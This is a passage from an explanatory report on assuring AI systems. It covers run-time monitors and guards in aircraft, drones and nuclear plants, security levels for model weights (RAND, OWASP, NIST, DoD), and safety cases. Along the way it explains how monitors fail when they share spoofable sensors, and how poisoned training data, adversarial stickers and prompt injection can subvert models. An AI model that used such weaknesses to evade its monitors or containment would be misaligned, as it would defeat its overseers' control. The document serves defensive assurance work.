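Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that two parts fail independently, although they think engineers can justify modest confidence that they do. Some situations are hard for any system to interpret. They cite an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. Two perception systems with different designs and training data could both misread a scene like that.

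Their preferred solution is a guard so simple and so thoroughly verified that it probably contains no faults. Engineers can then base the claim for the whole system on the chance that the guard is perfect, without having to estimate how often two flawed parts will fail together. This works well against shared design errors but does not help with shared sensors, because a guard with flawless code will still let the drone escape if it has the wrong position.

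### The evidence from flight

The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, has the best operating record. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the system uses satellite navigation and a digital terrain map to predict a crash and starts a recovery at the last instant. An F-16 recovers by rolling its wings level and pulling up. Air Combat Command reports that the laboratory's testing, which ended in 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By 2016 the Air Force had fitted the software to more than 600 F-16s.

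Defense One's sponsored article *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020) credits the system with saving ten pilots in nine F-16s. Asia Times attributes the same totals to an Air Force Safety Center spokesman.

These are impressive results for a monitor and backup, but the unassured component was a human pilot. Pilots tend to hit the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious, and none of those conditions affects the terrain map. A neural network that used the same map and satellite signal would share more causes of failure with the monitor. Also, even if the 1,670 test recoveries were independent trials, they would establish with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 560.

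Singletary and colleagues' Guardrails has a similar gap in its evidence, because it supervised only a human pilot in its flight tests. The tests covered 14 scenarios over five flights of the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force has modified for experiments. The team reports that Guardrails kept the aircraft within every limit on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot tried to break them. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related system that supervised a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A heading towards another aircraft.

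Learned controllers have flown the real X-62A under an older monitor. AFRL reports that AI agents performed fighter manoeuvres on 12 flights in December 2022. The programme then flew mock dogfights against crewed F-16s, and Edwards Air Force Base says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

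It could work that quickly partly because it did not change the aircraft's "safety trips". The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that this 1990s system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told the outlet that every test had been rated low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

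The trials have since become more demanding. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed jet over eight flights, which ended in April 2026. The AI also locked on to the target, which people had done in the dogfights. Aerospace Testing International reports that a parallel campaign tested improved safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaching limits set by its users.

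The X-62A trials are good evidence that a team can safely test an unproven learned controller when a trusted system surrounds it. They are much weaker evidence that the same approach would be safe on an aircraft without a crew, because the last layer of protection was a test pilot in the cockpit. A few dozen flights are also far too few to show an error rate as low as one unhandled error in ten million hours.

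### Monitors and recovery paths in nuclear plants

A nuclear plant has better safe states than an aircraft, because it can usually shut down. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes three kinds of monitor. For an AI system that adjusts a cooling valve, they might work as follows:

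- **An environment monitor** checks that the temperatures and pressures going into the system are within the range for which engineers assured it.
- **A health monitor** looks for signs of trouble inside the AI, such as low confidence or very different outputs for nearly identical inputs.
- **A behaviour monitor** keeps the valve position within limits that engineers know to be safe.

The behaviour monitor is the easiest to trust because it can be a few lines of conventional code. A health monitor usually depends on the network it is supposed to check, and Adelard warns against treating a network's confidence value as a probability. An environment monitor can easily check a temperature range, but checking whether a camera image resembles the training data is much harder. The report advises against relying heavily on current methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

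Adelard also separates the region where the system is safe from the region where it works well. Normal operation should lie inside both. If a disturbance pushes the system out of its normal range but it stays inside both regions, it may recover without help. If it leaves either region, a monitor should intervene and bring the plant to a safe state or hand control to something else, probably a person, since a conventional program that could do the AI's job would have made the AI unnecessary. An operator who has had little to do for hours may be a much less reliable backup than the X-62A's safety pilot.

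Nuclear plants already use several layers so that they depend less on any one intervention. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a control system that runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system that makes small corrections when the plant drifts, and a highly assured shutdown system. The safety case relies on the shutdown system, while the limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rarer. Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same arrangement for AI, with a learned safety system in the middle layer.

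Safe limits alone are not a reason to use AI. As Adelard points out, a random number generator would be just as safe if every output within the limits were acceptable. UK operators must reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, so they would also have to show that the AI does better than a conventional alternative.

### Where there is no simple check

The drone's monitor can work out from a few numbers whether the drone is inside its boundary. No comparable calculation can establish whether a camera image contains a pedestrian. A conventional program can check that a planned route avoids every known obstacle, but if the AI has missed the pedestrian, the program will approve a route straight through them. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements, five of which show the difficulty:

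| What checks the AI | Assurance of the whole system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Everything depends on the AI |
| A conventional guard that senses its surroundings without AI | Strong | It may intervene too often or too abruptly |
| A conventional guard that relies on the AI's picture of its surroundings | None | It misses whatever the AI missed |
| The same guard, using a picture built by several different AI systems | Weak | The systems may share blind spots |
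| Several AI systems, with a non-AI guard as the last resort | Strong, because of the last guard | The layers must not interfere with each other |

For a car, the non-AI guard would probably be some form of emergency braking. It cannot prevent every type of accident, and stopping suddenly on a motorway creates a new danger. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing braking systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against side-on collisions at junctions.

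In the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, perception failed even though the sensors worked. They detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other object. It never predicted her path, so a guard that relied on those predictions would have had none to use. A simpler system that treated her as an unidentified solid object might have done better, although Bloomfield and Rushby say it is hard to provide credible assurance even for a system like that.

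Open-ended language tasks are harder still. A conventional program can check that a chatbot's suggested drug dose is within published limits, but not that the diagnosis behind it is correct. Refusing to answer is a safe state for a homework helper, but it could be dangerous for a system that handles emergency calls. Designers of a general-purpose model cannot list the hazards a monitor should cover, because they do not know what people will use the model for. Restricting the model to one task makes the list more manageable.

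Adelard accepts a very high failure rate from an AI system, provided that conventional methods can judge each result before anyone uses it. For example, if the system proposes a hundred designs for a component and a trusted simulation rejects 99, the remaining one may still be useful. Such checks are rarely possible for an autonomous agent that carries out long sequences of actions. If a plan can't be judged in advance, a monitor can only react once the system has entered an unsafe state.

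The remaining option is to confine the system so that none of its possible actions can do serious harm, as with a robot in an enclosed space. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face showed that developers of software agents must assure the isolation itself. Under Nagarajan and colleagues' rule for monitors and backups, the barrier would need the assurance level that matches the worst harm the agent could do outside it.

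## Levels set by the attacker a system must withstand

Security specialists define their levels mainly by who might attack and what that attacker can do. They give much less weight to how often the system fails by itself, because an attacker can deliberately cause failures that are otherwise rare. For example, if a drone's neural network and its run-time monitor share a satellite receiver, the designers may expect both to go wrong together in only 1% of errors. An attacker with a radio transmitter can make both go wrong at will by feeding the receiver a false position.

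### Why failure rates say little about attacks

Safety engineers usually want to know how often a system will fail in the situations it normally meets. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance of meeting situation *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails there and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is the sum over all situations:

Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*).

A very rare situation adds almost nothing to this total. But an attacker ignores *p*(*x*) and looks for any *x* where *f*(*x*) = 1. Suppose a car's sign-reading network misreads a stop sign with a particular pattern of stickers on it. That pattern may never appear on ordinary roads, so the measured failure rate can be very low. But anyone who discovers the pattern can print it and stick it on a sign.

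Let *S*₁ be the set of situations that an amateur attacker could create for the system, and *S*₅ the set that a leading intelligence agency could create. Each set contains all the lower-numbered ones, because a stronger attacker can also do what a weaker one can. In principle, a system withstands attackers of class *k* if *f*(*x*) = 0 for every *x* in *S*ₖ. Nobody can check all of *S*ₖ in practice, so most security schemes define a level by the attacker's resources or by a list of controls that experts expect to be sufficient.

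Attackers can also keep trying. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) had experts estimate how likely a single operation was to succeed with various techniques, and warned that the overall chance of a break-in is higher when there are many operations. If each attempt has a 5% chance and 20 groups try independently, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and it is higher still if the groups learn from each other's failures.

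A lack of reported attacks is also weak evidence of security. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of publicly known attacks would understate the threat.

### RAND's five levels for model weights

RAND designed its scale to protect one asset, the weights of the most capable AI models. Weights are a model's parameters, and anyone who steals them can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. Each level includes the measures required by the levels below it.

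| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs | None listed |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | None listed |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme | 2 |
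| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware | 8 |

SL3 is the first level that requires a system to withstand insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A company at SL2 could have strong passwords and still have its model stolen by a disgruntled engineer.

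From SL4 upwards, RAND does not trust software alone for the most critical controls, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the system. If a model occupies two terabytes and the connection carries at most 100 kilobytes per second, copying it out would take about 230 days. An intruder who controls the software could raise a software limit, but not one built into the hardware. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be very useful and hardly affect legitimate users, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

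RAND said in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that more than 50 participants from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and elsewhere are working on a technical roadmap and a standard for SL5.

The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed about 30 specialists, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and asked how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND describes the lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that has adopted every SL4 measure has followed informed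 advice, but has no test result showing that it would stop an intelligence agency.

A high level also requires securing every route an attacker could take. Extra spending on software security does not make up for an unguarded server room, and strong protection for the main copy of the weights does little good if a forgotten copy sits on an ordinary server. An average score across the different measures would therefore be misleading.

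In July 2026, RAND extended the scheme with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which proposes five similar levels for the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. This knowledge is harder to protect than weights because an engineer can pass some of it on in a short conversation. The lowest two levels mostly extend ordinary company security. The highest two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work and travel, which would greatly change how researchers work.

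Neither scale covers attacks that manipulate a model without stealing anything. RAND's original list leaves out poisoned training data and most forms of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. An email assistant whose weights have SL5 protection could still follow instructions in a malicious email.

### Levels for the whole application

OWASP, an open-source security community, covers much more of the system in its AI Security Verification Standard, or AISVS. Version 1.0, the latest stable edition in late August 2026, has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, which run from training data to monitoring. OWASP gives each requirement one of three levels:

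- **Level 1** is a baseline for every AI application, including low-risk internal tools.
- **Level 2** is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions. OWASP recommends at least this level for most systems in production.
- **Level 3** is for critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI and other places where defenders expect sophisticated attacks.

The requirements are specific enough to test. Under one, the auditor verifies that an AI agent's credentials change on a defined schedule. But AISVS has no method for assessing risk, so each organisation must decide whether it needs Level 2 or Level 3. "Sophisticated attacks" is much vaguer than RAND's classes of attacker, so a bank and its auditor could easily disagree about whether the bank should expect them.

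*AI-DAL* (Cox, 2024) proposes a security scale adapted from aviation's five design assurance levels. It sets the level by the consequences if the AI system fails, without considering the attacker. Level E means no impact. Level D covers inconvenience to users and costs to the organisation, including the cost of a stolen model. At Level A, failure could physically harm people or cause social upheaval, such as a financial collapse.

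Cox leaves out threats and their likelihood to keep the scheme simple and make it last. Attack methods change quickly, but a failure at a company that checks identities for banks would lock customers out of their accounts whatever method the attacker used. Regulators could keep such a company at the same level and update the measures it needs as attacks change. Cox also wants to avoid imposing the strictest standards on everyone, since by some estimates safety-critical software costs 20 to 30 times as much as traditional software.

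That is a sensible way to decide how much is at stake. But Cox doesn't say which measures each level requires, so a developer who knows that a system is at Level B still doesn't know what to build or test. Level D suits the theft of a shop's recommendation system, where the shop bears most of the loss, but it seems far too low for the theft of some other models. If a stolen model could help someone attack a power grid, the assessor would also have to consider what the thief might do with it.

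In *AI Security Assurance*, Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) use "assurance level" to mean the assessor's confidence after an evaluation. The level ranges from basic, when significant risks remain, to high, when strong controls leave little risk. Their framework is still conceptual, and they acknowledge that it needs validation in real systems.

US government schemes start from a baseline, a standard set of security controls. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general catalogue of controls and three baselines. The low baseline is for systems where a breach would have limited effects, and the high baseline is for those where the effects could be severe or catastrophic. An overlay adjusts a baseline for a particular kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI systems, including generative AI assistants, predictive models and AI agents.

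An agency would still set the level by the possible impact of a breach, then use an overlay to add or adapt controls for AI. This should be easier than adopting a new scheme, because agency staff already assess ordinary systems against the same catalogue. NIST's 2025 paper was only a proposal, so a buyer should check which overlays are final before writing one into a contract.

### US defence practice

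The Pentagon already requires its organisations to categorise every system and select controls from CNSSI 1253, an instruction for national security systems. Version 2 of its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), dated 14 July 2025, explains how to apply these controls to AI.

The system's owner first considers the impact of losing confidentiality, integrity or availability. These impacts can differ a lot within one system. A weather model trained on public data may need little confidentiality, but its integrity matters a great deal if pilots use its forecasts to plan flights. The guide links threats at each stage of the system's life to suitable controls, drawing heavily on ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

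The team then assesses the model and adds the evidence to the security file for the infrastructure that hosts it. If scans reveal serious weaknesses that nobody can fix before deployment, the responsible official can refuse authorization to operate. An official who lets the system run anyway must justify the decision in writing, and the team must track the remaining risk.

The guide contains best practices, and each defence organisation can choose how to implement them. It does not apply to systems already in operation, although it encourages teams to use it when updating them. Teams are not allowed to skip required steps or accept unmanageable risks. Even so, two programmes could choose rather different controls for similar models, which makes the guide a weak basis for comparing suppliers.

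Congress has directed the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, according to *CMMC For AI?* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The framework, required by section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, must cover a model's code, weights and data, and address risks such as data poisoning and tampering. The Pentagon must build it into existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses defence contractors that handle certain kinds of regulated data. The Pentagon must also amend its procurement rules to require contractors to comply.

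Section 1513 sets its strictest requirements for highly capable systems that would interest the most serious attackers. In that respect, it is closer to RAND's approach than to AI-DAL. The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against slowing down AI development, so Congress has not asked for maximum security everywhere.

The framework did not yet exist when Crowell & Moring described the law in January 2026. Section 1513 required a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026 but set no deadline for the framework. The July 2025 guide predates the act and does not fulfil it. The certification scheme for contractors also began with a defence authorization act, for fiscal 2020, and was not final until autumn 2025. Section 1513 does not itself set a level for contractors to certify against, so until the new procurement rules take effect, a programme that needs one must specify it in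 the contract.

### What the measures stop and what they leave open

No single measure protects an AI system against every kind of attack. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) recommends several layers of safeguards at each phase of the system's life, in proportion to its main risks. The schemes introduce these layers at different levels.

**Provenance and access control** belong at the lowest level. Provenance records show where data, code and models came from. Access control limits who can read or change them. RAND includes access controls, logs and a review of software suppliers' reputations at SL1. The Pentagon's guide calls for an inventory of software components and for checks that nobody has altered the model.

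FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, cites an analysis by the security firm Koi.ai of ClawHub, an open marketplace for AI agent add-ons. The analysis found that 824 of about 10,700 add-ons, or roughly one in 13, were malicious or unauthorised. Some gave their creators access to everything the agent could reach. A digital signature would show whether someone had altered an add-on after publication, but not whether its publisher was honest. Similarly, access control keeps out strangers but does not stop authorised employees from abusing their access.

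Data-poisoning checks deserve serious effort once a system makes consequential decisions, which is roughly OWASP's Level 2. An attacker might add a few hundred training images of tanks with a small yellow mark, labelled "civilian lorry". The trained network could then recognise unmarked tanks perfectly and still miss any tank with the mark. Developers can compare the data with a trusted copy, inspect unusual labels and restrict who may add images. These checks are good at catching changes made after collection, but less useful if the images were already poisoned when the developers obtained them. A normal accuracy test won't reveal the problem unless it includes tanks with the mark.

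**Adversarial testing** means hiring people to attack the system before a real attacker does. RAND requires stronger testers at higher levels. SL2 requires outside reviews, and SL3 requires an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the design and code. SL4 adds ongoing research into possible attacks and testers with experience of intelligence agencies. This is a good principle, because a system that withstands a weak team may not withstand a strong one. But even an excellent team has limited time, and a state may spend years looking for a flaw the team missed.

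**Least privilege and separation** limit what an AI agent can do if someone takes control of it. Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions it needs. *C09 Orchestration and Agentic Action*, an earlier version of OWASP's chapter on agents, places separation at Level 1. At that level, the system runs each tool in an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network, and shuts it down if it exceeds its time or resource limits. Beard, in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, adds that the finished standard includes human approval for high-impact actions and a way to stop the agent. He works for a company that sells such testing, but the controls he lists are sensible for any agent that can change data or spend money. On 2 September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a further standard for controlling agents.

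These controls contain an attack but do not prevent one. An agent that can read confidential files and send email has the permissions it needs to leak those files. Its owner could remove the permission to send email or require a person to approve each message, but either change would make the agent less useful.

**Hardened or isolated hardware** appears mainly at RAND's top two levels. In confidential computing, the processor protects data even while working on it, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine should not be able to read the weights. At SL5, weights not in production use stay on a network with no outside connection. This hardware can stop attacks that defeat every software control, but it does not check whether the model's answers are safe. It also suits commercial models poorly, because they must answer customers online all day, and RAND concluded that companies needed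 more research before they could run such models at SL5.

### Whether a high level can rest on the model itself

Critics object that no known training method makes a model reliably resist adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat that model's particular defences. In adversarial training, for example, developers find inputs that fool the model and train it to handle them correctly, but an attacker who knows this can search for inputs the training did not include. If the critics are right, a high security level cannot depend on the model's own robustness, however many attacks its developers have already dealt with.

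Some researchers have tried to replace this contest with a mathematical guarantee. Certified robustness shows that a model *g* gives the same output for every input *x*′ within a distance *r* of the original input *x*:

*g*(*x*′) = *g*(*x*) whenever ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *r*.

For an image, *r* might allow a slight change to every pixel. An attacker can ignore that limit and put a large sticker in one corner. Distance is even harder to define for language, where adding "not" can reverse an instruction. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They point out that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect too much.

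OWASP's requirements seem to reflect the same difficulty. An earlier version of its robustness chapter, *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, requires adversarial training or similar hardening at Level 2 "where feasible". Level 3 adds tests with adaptive attacks, which must show no measurable loss of robustness from one release to the next. An easily fooled model could pass if it is no easier to fool than the previous release. The requirement helps catch updates that reduce robustness, but meeting it does not show that the model can withstand a sophisticated attacker.

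Defenders of security levels can reply that engineers can still grade the controls around the model. They can assume that an attacker will sometimes make the model do whatever the attacker wants, and work out what the model could do. If an assistant can read only one public folder and has no network access, a successful prompt injection may produce a wrong answer but can't empty a bank account. Engineers can assure the folder permissions and network barrier in the usual ways, as they would a run-time monitor. A contract could then require the barrier, but not the model, to withstand a criminal syndicate.

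The US Army is planning similarly for AI agents that defend its networks. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the system must keep a complete record of its actions and operate as if the network is already compromised. Administrators must be able to stop pending high-tier actions within seconds and reverse commands the agents have triggered. Wayne Sok, the Army's product manager for defensive cyber warfare, warned that vulnerable agents could expose the Army to attack.

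This reply is convincing for an agent whose permitted actions are harmless or easy to reverse. It is weaker for the Army's agents, whose job requires them to take defensive action on real networks. An attacker who makes harmless traffic look hostile could, without breaking any barrier, trick such an agent into disconnecting a friendly unit. An undo command would restore the connection, but perhaps not before the unit needed it.

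## Arguing a case for each system, and grading how deeply outsiders examine it

An attacker could trick a network-defence agent into disconnecting a friendly unit even if the agent had every control on its security checklist, because whoever wrote the list may never have considered that failure. Supporters of assurance cases think the developer of a new kind of system should state what the system will and won't do, then defend that claim with an argument and evidence. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call the result a safety case.

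### Why a list may not be enough

A checklist works well once experience has shown which precautions prevent which failures. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues argue in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025) that machine learning has not reached that point. It has no established safety practice and its designs vary considerably, so developers need to explain why their precautions are sufficient. Conventional software was in a similar position when it first spread into safety-critical products, and engineers responded by writing these explanations, known as safety cases. Regulators and standards bodies now require safety cases in fields such as nuclear energy and air traffic control.

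Separate checklists can also leave gaps between specialists. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that two teams assess. The security testers look for known weaknesses in its software, and the safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither team asks whether a misleading sticker or a false sensor signal could make the AI order a dangerous movement, so the robot passes both assessments. If the developer had to defend the claim that the robot won't injure anyone nearby, even when someone tampers with what its sensors detect, a reviewer would have good reason to ask about such attacks.

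Checklists are easy to audit and make it easy to compare suppliers, whereas a safety case needs a skilled reader, and two cases for similar products may look nothing alike. It seems sensible to keep checklists for conventional code, where they have a long record, and to write a safety case for the learned component and for the claim that all the checklists together are enough.

### A claim and the doubts about it

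Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through part of a hypothetical case that an AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test the system for kinds of attack that no one has invented yet, so the company promises to detect them after release and react quickly. This part of the case has four ingredients:

- **Claim:** the company will detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days.
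- **Argument:** the company will detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five, and shut the system down within one more. The argument also assumes that these steps follow each other without delay.
- **Evidence:** the company has, for example, successfully tested its emergency shutdown.
- **Doubts:** some past attacks stayed hidden for many weeks, and managers under pressure to keep the system online may not follow the shutdown procedure.

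Specialists call such doubts "defeaters". A defeater can concern the claim, the evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim. If a real shutdown once took three days, that contradicts the claim. If the clock was faulty during the test, the evidence is unreliable. If the test took place on a quiet Sunday, the evidence may be accurate but show little about a shutdown that would cut off millions of customers.

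Evidence also varies in how much it should change a reviewer's mind. If *C* is the claim and *E* the evidence, one measure of its weight is

P(*C* | *E*) − P(*C*),

the probability of the claim given the evidence, minus its probability beforehand. Suppose reviewers already thought the shutdown claim 90% likely, and a successful test raised that to 92%. The final figure looks good, but the test contributed only two percentage points.

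A second piece of evidence, *E*₂, multiplies the confidence that the first piece, *E*₁, has already given by

P(*E*₂ | *C* and *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁).

This ratio is large when the new result would be surprising given only the earlier evidence, but likely if the claim is true. The company would be expected to pass another test on a quiet Sunday, so the ratio for that result would be close to one. It could easily fail a surprise test during a product launch, so passing that test would add more support for the claim.

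### Building the case: AMLAS and the US defence framework

Paterson and colleagues, who work at the University of York, developed a method called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, which they illustrate with a network that detects road signs for a self-driving car:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers start from the safety requirements for the whole car and work out how the detector could contribute to an accident. If it misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it reads a sign meant only for vehicles leaving a motorway, but misjudges where the sign is, the car may brake on the main carriageway.
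2. **Requirements.** They translate the car's requirements into requirements for the model and show that the two are equivalent. "Stop at stop signs" might become a minimum detection rate at 50 metres, including in rain and low sun.
3. **Data.** They set requirements for the images used to train, validate and test the model.
4. **Learning.** They choose a training approach and produce a candidate model that should meet the requirements.
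5. **Verification.** They test the candidate on images that were not in the training data.
6. **Deployment.** They check that the car still meets its original safety requirements with the model installed.

These steps resemble EASA's learning assurance, but each AMLAS stage also produces a section of the safety case. The method supplies argument patterns with blanks for the system's details, which engineers fill in during development. They may have to return to earlier stages. For example, if verification shows that the detector fails in fog, the team might tighten the requirements, collect more foggy images and retrain the model.

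Reusing patterns saves work and spreads good practice, but Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that it can be dangerous if engineers apply an argument where it doesn't fit. They report uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. However, the method is mainly for supervised learning that finishes before deployment, and they designed it for traditional components such as image classifiers. A chatbot developer could borrow the structure but would have to write many of the arguments from scratch.

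Kapusta and colleagues' framework is broader and covers any AI-enabled defence system. It comes from staff of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Every case has the same top-level claim, that within its defined scope the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. The claim covers outcomes as well as risks, so a drone that is perfectly safe but can't find its target would not meet it.

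A programme works in three phases, preparing for assurance, establishing it and then maintaining it. An assurance plan sets out how the team will build the case and keep it valid. Three principles guide the work. No system is free of risk, so the team has to show that the remaining risks are acceptable for the mission. Testers and commanders must be able to see which data and analyses support each claim. Oversight must continue after fielding, with new checks at intervals or after important events.

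The framework is also meant to speed up fielding. Programmes already produce safety analyses, security reports and ethics reviews, and they could use these as evidence in a single case instead of repeating tests. Kapusta and colleagues expect most of the time saved to come from clearer and more consistent requirements. That is plausible, but in 2025 the templates and worked examples that would help programmes apply the framework were still to be produced.

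Under the framework's definitions, a system is "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it. A commander who badly needs the system may accept a case with little evidence. The framework also lets developers choose their own risk assessment methods, so two programmes could reach "assured" with very different amounts of evidence. A buyer comparing them needs a way to grade the cases.

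### How strong a case has to be

Barrett and colleagues argue that the required confidence should rise with the system's criticality. Aviation and car industry standards specify how much rigour each level of risk requires. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have no such standard and must decide for themselves when they have done enough. Engineers could use a measure of confidence to decide when to stop work on a less critical system. The measure would be less useful for a highly critical system, because engineers should probably make the maximum effort anyway.

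Bloomfield and Rushby's idea of graduated assurance would give safety cases something like the levels in aviation. A lower level permits weaker evidence or a less complete argument. For the seven-day claim, a low level might accept one shutdown test that staff knew about in advance, while a high level might require several surprise tests. A low level might also let the company assume there are no delays between the steps. DO-178C already does something similar when it drops low-level requirements at level D. Accepting weaker evidence seems safer than accepting a less complete argument, because reviewers can see and question thin evidence but may not notice a missing step.

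Bloomfield and Rushby also developed Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues use to assess a case. Reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound and that the evidence is weighty enough. They then search for defeaters, try to resolve them, and judge whether the risk from any remaining doubts is acceptable. Calculating an overall probability is optional and comes last.

The seven-day argument has seven parts that need a probability: three pieces of evidence and four linking assumptions. If the parts are independent and the claim needs all of them, its probability is their product:

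P(*C*) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₇.

A more cautious method adds up the doubts and gives a lower bound:

P(*C*) ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*₇)].

Barrett and colleagues chose illustrative values of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence and between 70% and 90% for the assumptions. Multiplying them gives an overall confidence of about 17%. The cautious method adds up the doubts instead, and because they total 150%, it gives no confidence. To reach 95% overall, each of the seven parts would need about 99.3% under either method. A full safety case is much larger, and with 100 independent parts at 99.3% each, the product would be only about 50%.

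These figures are weak evidence of how safe a system is. Experts often have to guess the probabilities, especially for future attacks. The parts are not really independent either, since the same team and budget may support both detection and shutdown. The methods also penalise thoroughness, because every extra claim that is at all uncertain lowers the total, even if the developer added it to state a hidden assumption. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust for this by hand, but those adjustments are subjective too.

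To make the estimates easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues tried a panel of language models in place of human experts. Other people could repeat the procedure and inspect its reasoning, but a panel can be consistently wrong. Barrett and colleagues think the method needs more research and expect human experts to take part for now.

Practitioners are sceptical of numerical confidence in general. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, in which 13 viewed the numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. They also cite Graydon and Holloway's finding that some proposed methods could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby think their method avoids those problems because reviewers check the logic first, but they too advise against relying on the absolute figures.

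The numbers are more useful for comparing options. In the example, resolving the doubt about slow detection would raise the overall figure from 17% to 25%, while resolving the one about managers who delay a shutdown would raise it only to 20%. A team with time for one investigation would probably choose detection, particularly if it needs less effort. This ranking could hold even if all the starting figures were somewhat wrong.

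If a buyer needs a probability for the system itself, the developer should state it in the claim. "The system poses no cyber risk" is a strong claim that few arguments could support. "The chance of an attack causing more than $1 billion of damage is at most 1% a year" is weaker, but reviewers might have more confidence in it. The developer would have to design the argument, and perhaps the system, to justify the 1% figure.

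Barrett and colleagues recommend giving executives a chart that separately rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. This is better than a single grade because executives can see whether a case is weak for lack of testing or because experts disagree about what the tests mean.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs. Such a case would be harder to grade than one for a finished product, because nobody could test the model yet. The evidence would have to come largely from earlier or smaller models, forecasts of the new model's abilities, and the controls around the training run. Reviewers could test the controls in advance, so a sensible case would rest more on them than on the forecasts.

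### Who challenges the developer

Critics object that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. A team whose job is to show that its system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. For instance, the team might test for a dangerous ability with a task so difficult that the model fails, even though the model could do harm in easier ways. A polished argument based on such a test could mislead readers more than an incomplete checklist would.

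Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will be biased and recommend having other people argue against them, much as a court has a prosecutor as well as a defence lawyer. The developers first look for flaws in their own case. Colleagues of theirs who did not work on it then try to find more, followed by outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers. After each round, the developers fix the problems they can and record the remaining doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved said it helped that the reviewers had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

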